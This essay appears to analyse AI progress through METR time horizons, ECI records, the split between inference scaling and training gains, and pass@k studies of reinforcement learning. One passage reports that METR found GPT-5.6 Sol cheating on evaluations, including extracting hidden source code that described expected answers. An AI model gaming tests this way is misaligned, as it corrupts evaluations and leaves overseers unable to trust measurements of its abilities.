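METR's doubling time depends on where the calculation starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these figures for its old and new sets of tasks:

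| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Part of the measured speed-up comes from a change in the test tasks. METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that would take a person at least eight hours. On the expanded set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models were the same. But the doubling time also shortens on the original set, from 196 days to 109, so the change in tasks does not explain all of the acceleration.

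METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths, and the model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Until 3 March 2026, a mistake in this calculation made the curves too shallow, which overstated the horizons of the strongest models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction shortened recent horizons by up to 20%. The doubling times in the table date from January, before the correction, but the correction shouldn't change them much, because a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling and horizons had doubled more than six times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

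The choice of method can matter much more for individual models. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, but it occasionally fails tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR counted those failures as successes, the horizon fell to nine hours, because a better record on short tasks makes the curve steeper. Leaving out METR's published tasks lowers the horizon to about seven hours.

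*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's old tasks were in the range of one to four hours, where most of the progress of 2025 occurred, and that the topics of all tasks are public. A laboratory could therefore improve its score by training on similar problems, even without meaning to. METR's comparison partly answers this objection, because removing the published tasks changes most models' horizons by only 5% to 10%. Anthropic also told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. But a laboratory that knows the topics could still train on problems like the private ones. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR (2026), agreed that many people overstate the precision of the measurements, but stood by the core results. Those results seem right to me only for the long trend, since a difference of a few hours between two recent models means very little.

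By June 2026, METR could barely measure the newest models. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives the model a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the cheating attempts leaves several of the most informative long tasks without data and raises the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes raises it to over 270 hours.

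METR does not consider any of the three values robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so the same runs could suggest either no progress or a huge leap. Other benchmarks make a huge leap unlikely. On the ECI, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1, slightly below the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 reached in June.

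As of early September, METR had last updated *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Its measurements are therefore good evidence of faster progress up to 2025, but they can hardly show whether progress sped up again in 2026.

### Was there another jump at the end of 2025?

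If the models crossed a broad capability threshold when programmers noticed a change, we might expect the ECI to have jumped too. The table compares ECI records with a straight line fitted only to the seven reasoning-model records up to October 2025, so later models did not affect the forecast.

| Release date | Record-setting model | ECI score | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 153.1 |
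| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.9 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 155.8 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.8 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 158.5 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 160.1 |

The records around December are close to the forecast, given that the scores are uncertain by about two points either way. The gaps were larger in the spring of 2026, which may mean that progress sped up a little then, but Karpathy and others had changed how they worked before that.

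Claude Opus 4.5, the model programmers most often credit, never held the record on Epoch AI's index, the ECI. It scored 150.0, the same as GPT-5 from August and three points below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released six days earlier. The ECI covers much more than programming, so a model could improve at coding without its score rising much. But METR's software tasks show no break in the trend either. On the new tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 214, which implies a doubling time of about 190 days. On the old tasks, the doubling time is about 100 days, close to the trend since 2024.

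The lack of a jump fits a usefulness threshold well, but it is also consistent with better harnesses or with improvements that these tests miss. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, so a model doesn't score higher for guessing what a vague request means or for leaving code that is easier to check.

Steady averages can also hide abrupt changes on particular tasks. METR lists published tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 did not always complete. Opus 4.6, released ten weeks after Opus 4.5, raised the success rate from 0% to 100% on one research task and from 0% to 83% on a task that involved finding a formula to fit data. These jumps look like small capability thresholds, but a moderate improvement could look the same, because METR usually makes only about eight attempts per task and the scoring is pass-or-fail.

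### What changed in 2024?

The clear break therefore came about a year before the programmers changed their minds, though its date is somewhat uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the ECI's growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024. The 90% interval for that date ended in August, a few weeks before the first reasoning models came out.

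The early date may be a product of the method, so it does not rule out reasoning models as the cause. The method required the lines before and after the break to meet, so it could not represent a sudden jump. If the newer, separate line for reasoning models is extended backwards, it crosses the line for non-reasoning models in about February 2024. A jump in September can therefore look like a bend several months earlier.

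METR's results suggest that non-reasoning models were improving too. In its original series, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a time horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024, and o1-preview reached 22 minutes in September. Six weeks later, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 30 minutes. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, and the first reasoning model had no obvious advantage on software tasks. OpenAI's full o1 reached 39 minutes in December.

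A more exact date for any speedup would not establish its cause. Epoch AI lists three changes that came within the same few months: laboratories used more test-time compute, they did more reinforcement learning after the initial training, and models began to write out their reasoning. A trend line through release dates can't separate the effects of these changes, because the new models generally had all three. Testing the same model on the same problems with short and long chains of thought would at least measure the effect of longer thinking.

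## How much of the gain comes from thinking longer?

Most of the first reasoning models' gain on mathematics benchmarks came from longer chains of thought. By one calculation, the share was 82% on one set of competition problems and 92% on another. Longer thinking probably explains less of the progress since then, because newer models often match an older model's score with far fewer tokens. The shares also don't show how well the older models would have done if they could have thought for as long.

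### How longer thinking helps

A language model produces each token with one run through its network, called a forward pass. The network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps the model can carry out in one pass. A chain of thought gets around this limit by letting the model write down an intermediate result and use it in later passes. To find the cause of the double charge, for example, a model might have to follow a payment request through six functions in four files. It may not manage that in one pass, but it can write down each function before looking for the next. A long chain also lets the model check a guess and drop it if it is wrong.

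*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, like the one in its title. On hard questions about sentences at the sixth level of complexity, Claude's accuracy was 18.0% with thinking turned off and 58.8% with it on. When the sentences described implausible events, which makes guessing harder, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 60.8% with thinking on. But on medium-difficulty questions about the simplest implausible sentences, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 82.5% with thinking on.

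Researchers usually plot a model's score against the logarithm of the number of tokens it writes, so that each equal step to the right multiplies the tokens by the same factor. The points often lie close to a straight line:

score = a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Here b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in tokens adds. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord considers it fairly typical for a score to rise from 20% to 80% when the tokens increase a hundredfold. In that case b is 30, and each doubling adds about 9 points. Going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 then adds as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000. The line must flatten eventually, since no score can exceed 100%.

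A model can score higher on such a plot either by writing more, which moves it right along its line, or by giving better answers with the same number of tokens, which moves the whole line up. If the line slopes upwards, moving it up is the same as moving it left, because the new model reaches any given score with fewer tokens. With b at 30, a model that needs a third as many tokens scores about 14 points higher at the same token count.

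### Dividing the gain between training and length

*Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, October 2025) uses such plots to separate the two effects. Ord compares Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model with an adjustable thinking budget, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and assumes that Anthropic trained the newer model from the older one. He calls the older one a base model, but it was already a finished assistant, so I will call it the starting model.

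On MATH level 5, a set of high-school competition problems, he drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different lengths of thinking. At the starting model's length, the line was 6 points above the starting model's actual score. He credited those points to reinforcement learning, since the length was the same. The reasoning model also benefits from thinking up to 30 times as long, which added another 28 points. He credited these 28 points, out of a total gain of 34, to longer thinking.

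| Benchmark | Points gained at equal length | Further points from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The figure for Mock AIME is probably too high, because a straight line fits badly when scores are close to zero. When Ord tried S-shaped curves instead, longer thinking still contributed much more than training. On all three benchmarks, the reasoning model wrote about twice as much as the starting model even with thinking turned off. Ord therefore had to extend his line beyond the data to compare them at equal length, which makes the results less reliable. He also compared only one pair of models.

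### Why another estimate came out at half

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had already analysed the same two models and attributed about half the gain to training and about half to longer thinking. They measured the gain differently, by asking how many times more computation the older model would have needed in ordinary next-token training to match the reasoning model. They called this ratio the compute-equivalent gain.

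The gain from thinking longer can be estimated as an equivalent increase in training computation. One analysis fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of a family of models and the computation used to train each. It then found the computation at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score and divided that by the computation used to train the older model. The ratio was about nine for o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. It was around ten for the Claude models, although individual estimates ranged from 1 to 100.

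A test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off and on separated the gain due to training from the gain due to thinking. These gains multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

But with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain that Ho and Berg credited to training must have come from the extra length. By Ord's figures for MATH, where 30 times as many tokens add 28 points, each doubling would add nearly 6 points, about as much as he credits to training altogether. Counting one doubling as training would raise training's share from 18% to about 34%. I think Ord's split is better because it at least tries to compare equal lengths, but I wouldn't rely on the exact percentages.

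Longer thinking also helps much more with some tasks than others. On about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, reasoning models were essentially no better than non-reasoning ones. They gained little on GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photograph was taken, perhaps because thinking longer doesn't help a model recognise a landscape. Reasoning models scored more than five points higher on most of the other benchmarks, but benchmarks tend to have short answers that are easy to check, which suits these models.

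### Could more training replace longer thinking?

Ord thinks laboratories would need an impractical amount of extra reinforcement learning to get the same gains without the long chains of thought that users now pay for. When OpenAI launched o1, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%.

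The training line is about half as steep as the thinking line, so multiplying the thinking by k is worth as much as multiplying the training by k². For example, a hundredfold increase in thinking matches a 10,000-fold increase in training. Later charts from OpenAI roughly agree. The score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as training increased 10,000-fold from early o1 to o3. With about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, o3 needed about a third of the tokens to match o1, as the formula predicts.

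Scaling up reinforcement learning was still cheap at first, because laboratories did so little of it. If it adds 1% to the cost of training a model, ten times as much adds only 10%. Once it costs as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord thought in October 2025 that laboratories were close to this point and could make only one more tenfold increase cheaply.

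Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and Ord read the slopes from a small number of points. The missing numbers are the weaker objection, since a later version of Ord's analysis, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reproduces a chart with relative amounts of computation marked, and both horizontal axes cover a hundredfold range. But almost all the evidence still comes from one company.

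The slope may also change. Epoch AI points to a study in which one training method had more than twice the slope of an older one, though the study used much less computation than o1 or o3. If a laboratory doubled the slope of its training line, a hundredfold increase in training would match a hundredfold increase in thinking. The 10,000-fold figure is therefore best read as an estimate for OpenAI's early methods. Epoch AI does accept that models solve harder problems after reinforcement learning largely because they can make good use of longer outputs.

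### How long do the high costs last?

A laboratory pays to train a model once, but each long chain of thought the model writes adds a new cost. Ord argues that this recurring cost changes the economics of AI. Epoch AI answers that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million tokens to reach that score, at roughly a third of the total cost.

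The number of tokens fell nearly ninefold in this example but the cost fell only threefold, so the price per token must have almost tripled even as the finished task became cheaper. Conversely, a new model that charges the same per token but thinks 30 times as long costs 30 times as much per task. The price per task at a stated success rate is therefore the better measure for someone deciding whether to use a model.

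Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 now would cost $5,000 to $10,000 after a year and $500 to $2,000 after two. The estimate may be too optimistic for real work because it relies on benchmarks. Small models trained to imitate larger ones do particularly well on benchmarks and can be more brittle on other tasks.

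Prices have continued to fall in 2026. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol came within one point of Claude Fable 5 on a broad index of ability from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, at roughly half the estimated cost per task. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost. On the firm's coding index, Astra tied at about 60% of the cost, mainly because it used fewer tokens than any other agent. Rival companies may have different profit margins, so these comparisons are only a rough guide to the computation involved.

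Ord and Epoch AI are mostly describing different customers. A company that needs the newest ability as soon as it appears may have to pay for a lot of thinking, while one that can wait a year will probably pay much less for the same result.

### More attempts instead of longer ones

The most expensive early demonstration of test-time compute was a preview of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. It was tested on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out the rule connecting a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. GPT-4o had scored 5%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the preview scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

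Attempts averaged about 56,000 tokens in both versions, so the extra computation went into more attempts of the same length, although people often cite this as an example of longer thinking. Using about 170 times as much computation added 12 points, or roughly 5 points for each tenfold increase. That is far below the 30 points that Ord considers typical for longer thinking, though improvement is also harder when a model already solves three quarters of the puzzles.

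ARC Prize now estimates that the o3 preview cost $26 per puzzle with six attempts and $4,560 with 1,024. It has to estimate because OpenAI never sold the preview. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) quoted $6,677 for running the six-attempt version on all 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize later revised its assumed price per token and now lists the same run at $66,772.

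The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). It had less test-time compute than the preview, but it was also a different model that OpenAI had tuned for chat. OpenAI had also trained the preview on most of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, but said it had not done so with the released model. We therefore can't use the drop to measure how much the extra computation helped.

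At high effort, the released model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles. Its slower answers were more often wrong, probably because it spent longer on harder puzzles. When it solved a puzzle at both medium and high effort, it generally used more tokens at high effort.

### Effort settings in 2026

Many models now let users choose how much effort the model spends, so the same model can be compared at different lengths of thinking. The difference can be small at the top of the range. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both the "high" and "max" settings. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored 88.3% at "high" and 90.4% at "max".

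On the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the "max" setting solved eight that "high" missed but failed three that "high" solved, so some of the difference between the settings may be luck. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, performance typically levels off as models think for longer. ARC-AGI-1 is no longer much use for testing the effect of longer thinking, because ARC Prize's *Results* lists recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all at 98.5%.

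The gap between model generations is far larger. In April 2025, raising o3's effort from low to medium on ARC-AGI-2 roughly doubled the cost per puzzle, from $1.22 to $2.52, and raised its score from 1.9% to 2.9%. Fifteen months later, Claude Opus 5 scored above 88%. It's hard to believe that o3 could have reached that score just by thinking for longer. The higher score doesn't prove that Opus 5 is better at unfamiliar problems in general, because laboratories had more than a year to train on puzzles of this kind.

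Thinking longer can also lower the total cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on the benchmark's interactive puzzles, the model scored 35.2% at a cost of $49,791 with its effort set to "none", and 62.7% at a cost of $26,098 with it set to "max". Presumably it made fewer useless moves when it thought first.

### Answering without a chain of thought

A more direct way to remove the effect of longer thinking is to make models answer immediately, with no intermediate text, so that all of their reasoning happens inside the forward pass. If newer models can solve harder problems under this restriction, longer thinking can't explain that improvement. Setting the reasoning effort to "none" is a weaker test, because a model may still reason in its visible answer or in notes to itself.

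Epoch AI reports that reasoning ability within a single forward pass appears to be growing exponentially. It doesn't think reinforcement learning is the cause. Citing a post by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, it says more reinforcement learning doesn't seem to fit more reasoning steps into each pass. The improvement may instead come partly from larger networks, which would also make each token more expensive.

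This growth would add a cause that Ord's division between reinforcement learning and length doesn't cover. Suppose a new network can do two dependent steps in a pass where the old one did one. A chain of thought that used to need 10,000 tokens might then need only 5,000, which would add about 9 points on Ord's typical line even if the user allows no more thinking. The better network would also make long chains more useful, since it can do more steps per token.

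But fast growth can start from a very low level. An agent that can do a short calculation in one pass still can't search 300,000 lines of billing code without writing anything down. So models can get better at answering immediately and still need long chains of thought for nearly all the work programmers now delegate.

### Is using long thought an ability of the model?

Ord divides the gain using three measurements, and a full comparison would need a fourth. The table gives the gains on MATH over the starting model's ordinary score.

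| | Ordinary length | About 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | unknown |
| Reasoning model | 6 points | 34 points |

If the starting model would have gained nothing from 30 times as many tokens, we could credit the training with all 34 points. We could equally say, as Ord does, that 28 of those points disappear without the extra tokens. If the starting model would have gained 10 points from the extra tokens, then 6 points come from training alone, 10 come from length alone and 18 require both.

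Some evidence suggests the missing figure is low. ARC Prize wrote of o3's results that "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4" and get the same scores, though it didn't report a test of this. It later recorded scores of 5.5% for Grok 3 and 4.4% for Llama 4 Maverick on what appears to be ARC-AGI-1, but these were ordinary short runs. Auto-GPT is stronger evidence. It let GPT-4 write at any length, but often repeated the same task until someone stopped it. Still, none of this evidence is about MATH, where a model may gain more from checking its work.

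Ord acknowledges that training made the long chains useful. His division of the gain is most helpful for working out costs, because it shows how much of the gain a user has to keep paying for. It is less helpful for deciding whether the models crossed a capability threshold, because that depends on the token budget at which we compare them. With short answers, reinforcement learning added only 4 to 9 points on the three benchmarks, far too little to count as a threshold. With long answers, the same training may have turned a model that wasted most of its tokens into one that solved most of the problems.

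## Does training add abilities or make rare successes common?

In experiments on small open models, reinforcement learning has mostly made rare successes common. Before this training, the models could usually solve the same problems if given a few hundred attempts. There is weaker evidence that the training also lets models solve problems they couldn't solve before. The two effects are hard to tell apart on long tasks, because a task that seemed impossible can become routine if a tiny success rate rises enough.

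### Counting many attempts

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and about a 95% chance in 300. These figures come from the pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate per attempt and k is the number of attempts.

Researchers don't know p, so they draw n samples and count the c correct ones. Using c/n for p in the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. The usual estimator works out what share of all possible groups of k samples would contain a correct one:

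pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. With four samples and one correct, three of the six possible pairs contain the correct one, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%, whereas the first formula would give 44%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of these estimates over all its problems.

With a good verifier, an engineer can't tell a higher p from a larger k by looking at the result. Suppose a perfect test suite checks repairs of the double charge, and she sees only a repair that passes. A model that succeeds 1% of the time and makes 100 attempts produces a working repair in 63% of cases, the same as a model that succeeds 63% of the time and makes one attempt. She would notice the difference in her bill, which would be about 100 times higher for the first model if attempts cost the same. She would also notice it without the tests,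 because only about one of the first model's 100 candidates would work.

### The original claim

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly came from Alibaba's Qwen family, and worked on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models were well ahead on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and usually overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

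The researchers also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through its training. These are its scores on the problems it trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On similar problems that the model had not trained on, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. In the first row, the base model's 9.9% is an average over problems with very different success rates. If it had a 9.9% chance on every problem, it would solve practically all of them in 256 attempts. It solved two thirds, so its chance on the remaining third must have been far lower.

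One likely reason pass@256 fell is that training favours the approaches that worked, so the model stops trying others that would occasionally have succeeded. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

A model could get some of these answers right by luck. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought behind the correct answers to the hardest problems. On the AIME, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. They found the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck.

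Yue and colleagues later presented the work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, where it was a runner-up for best paper. They concluded that the base model limits what its trained version can do, which is a stronger claim than their data support. In their experiments, the base models did as well as their trained versions once both had a few hundred attempts. As further evidence for a limit, they showed that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they did this for only two problems.

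### Can cleverer sampling replace training?

If training only raises the probability of solutions that were already likely, it should be possible to get the same effect without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by raising the probability of each complete answer to a power, such as 2 or 4, which makes likely answers even more likely.

Suppose a model can start a solution in two ways. The first start leads to one complete answer with probability 0.4, and the second leads to three complete answers with probability 0.2 each. Ordinary sampling picks the first start 40% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers gives the first start a weight of 0.16 and the second 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so the model picks the first 57% of the time. The more common method squares the probability of each next step, which compares 0.4² with 0.6² and picks the first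 start only 31% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of complete answers therefore favours a step that leads to one likely solution over a step that leads to many unlikely ones.

Nobody can list every complete answer, so the method approximates this. The model writes a block of text, goes back to a random point, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version depending mainly on the probability it assigns to each version. After several rewrites, it moves on to the next block. The method needs no verifier, but it uses a lot of test-time compute. With 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block, the model writes over 40 tokens for every token in the final answer.

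Karan and Du report that this nearly matched reinforcement learning on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, and sometimes beat it on programming tasks unlike those in the training. But Zhang, Lu and colleagues ran the same method on three other base models in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), and on MATH-500 it gave only 18% to 27% of the improvement that reinforcement learning gave. On the harder AIME problems, it was no better overall than always taking the most likely next token, and more of the answers ended in repetition or never reached a result. Different models and a limit of 8,192 tokens may explain part of the disagreement. Still, favouring outputs that are already likely under the base model seems to account for only a small part of what training does.

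### What does training change?

Zhang and colleagues then ran a small base model, Qwen3-4B, alongside its trained version. The base model wrote the text, but wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed, they used the trained model's choice. Replacing only about 4% of the tokens recovered 90% of the trained model's improvement in pass@1 on 120 AIME problems.

The paper's subtitle calls these "a few decisions", but 4% of a 6,200-token answer is about 250 tokens. Most of the replacements the researchers examined were ordinary changes of wording, and it's unclear how many mattered. The trained model's "Wait" is the best-known sign of a model checking its own work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed places cut pass@1 from 10.0% to 4.5%. The model apparently has to detect when a check is needed.

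A larger run with up to 512 samples per problem gave these scores:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 20.8% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained | 19.8% | 29.6% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Mixture | 19.0% | 29.7% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The first two rows repeat the pattern that Yue and colleagues found. One attempt by the trained model was worth about four by the base model. But the trained model's answers were twice as long, so its advantage shrinks to roughly a factor of two with a perfect verifier and equal numbers of tokens.

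The mixture's results make it seem less likely that the base model limits what training can achieve. The mixture solved more problems in 256 attempts than the trained model did, which suggests that the trained model had learned useful choices but lost variety. The mixture's lead over the base model is less certain, because the 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to almost 11 points. Zhang and colleagues also note that a limited number of samples can't reveal every solution a model can write.

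Some of the improvement in such experiments has little to do with reasoning. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and counted an answer as correct only if it had the right value in the required format. A short training run raised the score from 5.0% to 17.5%. When the researchers ignored the format, accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%, so most of the gain came from the model learning how to present answers it could already find.

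A further 2,000 training steps raised accuracy without the format requirement from 30.0% to 40.8%. The researchers call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning, and it probably is, although the test appears to have had only about 120 questions. But because they measured single attempts, the result does not show that the model could solve anything new. The newly solved questions may have been ones the earlier model sometimes solved.

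In a separate test, Du and colleagues took 29 school-level word problems that a base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but that its trained version got right. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. But it solved them in 23.5% of single attempts on average, so these successes weren't rare before training. The test gives little evidence about problems that a base model solves once in 10,000 attempts.

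How much training adds beyond what a few worked examples can do also depends on how hard the problems are. On the school problems, showing the untrained model a few worked examples raised its accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the same as the 76.0% it reached with reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500, the examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, while training raised it to 61.4%.

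### Evidence that training can add abilities

The clearest reason to expect a limit is how the training works. The common method compares each attempt only with the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. If they all fail, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from them. In groups of eight, all the attempts fail 92% of the time if the model solves the problem on 1% of attempts, and more than 99% of the time if it solves it on 0.1%.

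Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this. They gave each model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the problems at the edge of its ability. They then trained it on a teacher model's solutions to about 20 of these problems, and continued with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Before the curriculum, the models failed in 538 cases, counting each problem once for each model that missed it. Afterward, they solved 226 of these but failed in 38 cases where they had previously succeeded.

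The starting scores in the curriculum study were suspiciously low, which weakens what otherwise looks like good evidence for new abilities. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 23% of the 2024 AIME problems and 12% of the 2025 ones within 256 attempts. Zhang and colleagues measured 68% for the base version of that model on four years of AIME problems, including these two. Even after training, the curriculum study's model reached only 50% and 33%. The two groups may have used different prompts or length limits, and part of the curriculum's gain may come from fixing a problem with format or length. The gain also can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because the training used the teacher's solutions.

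Those solutions provide a small amount of distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's output. When all of a model's own attempts at a problem fail, reinforcement learning has no successes to reinforce, but distillation can still help because it supplies a correct solution. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the long chains of thought of DeepSeek's R1. It did better than its base model at every number of attempts, so there was no crossing point. This shows that a small model can acquire solutions it would almost never have written by itself. But R1 is a much larger model that had gone through reinforcement learning, and the experiment doesn't show whether R1's own base model could already have produced those solutions.

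Training may have more room to add new abilities to agents, because an agent can use what it learns in one step to choose the next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, added a limit on tool use to pass@k. Their PASS@(k, T) is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds when each run has at most T rounds of tool use. For example, an agent might have to find the nationality of a film's director. With one search it can find the director's name but then has to guess the nationality, and starting over doesn't help. With a second search it can look up that name.

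The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions that needed two searches. They then tested each version on 100 new questions of each kind, using 64 runs of up to five rounds.

| Type of question | Untrained | After imitation of worked examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
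| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the agent gained five questions and lost one after reinforcement learning. Zhai and colleagues treat this as a real expansion, but if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. With the independent searches included, the agent gained ten questions and lost two, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is some evidence of expansion, but it is limited and comes from one small model. The agent improved mostly at using the information it found, and the researchers say training shifted it towards strategies it already used before training.

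Imitation had the opposite effect on the dependent searches. The model trained to imitate worked examples of the same 200 questions could no longer answer seven questions it could answer before, but it could answer three new ones. So imitating good solutions doesn't always widen the range of problems a model can solve, even though learning from R1 did.

### When does a difference in degree become a difference in kind?

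Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it can solve with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this definition means training can't expand the boundary, because a language model gives every possible next token some probability and so will eventually produce any solution short enough for it to write. Even choosing tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a particular 100-token solution once in 10^500 attempts on average.

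Researchers often sample in a way that drops the least likely tokens, so some solutions get a probability of exactly zero, but which ones depends on the sampling settings. The boundary between problems a model can and can't solve is only meaningful for a stated number of attempts, and even then it is imprecise. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time still has about an 8% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If a problem stays unsolved after 256 attempts, we can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 1.2%.

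The k that separates the two kinds of difference depends on how much each attempt and check costs. If each attempt to repair the double charge costs a dollar, the engineer may stop at ten. A laboratory may pay for 100,000 attempts at a famous open problem if a computer can check the answers. A rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 50% gives the engineer a new ability, while it only saves money for the laboratory, which could already rely on the old model.

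The length of the task matters even more. Suppose a solution requires several choices, all of which must be right, and training raises the model's chance of getting each one right from 60% to 95%.

| Decisive choices | Average attempts per success, before | Average attempts per success, after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 165 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 27,000 | 2.8 |
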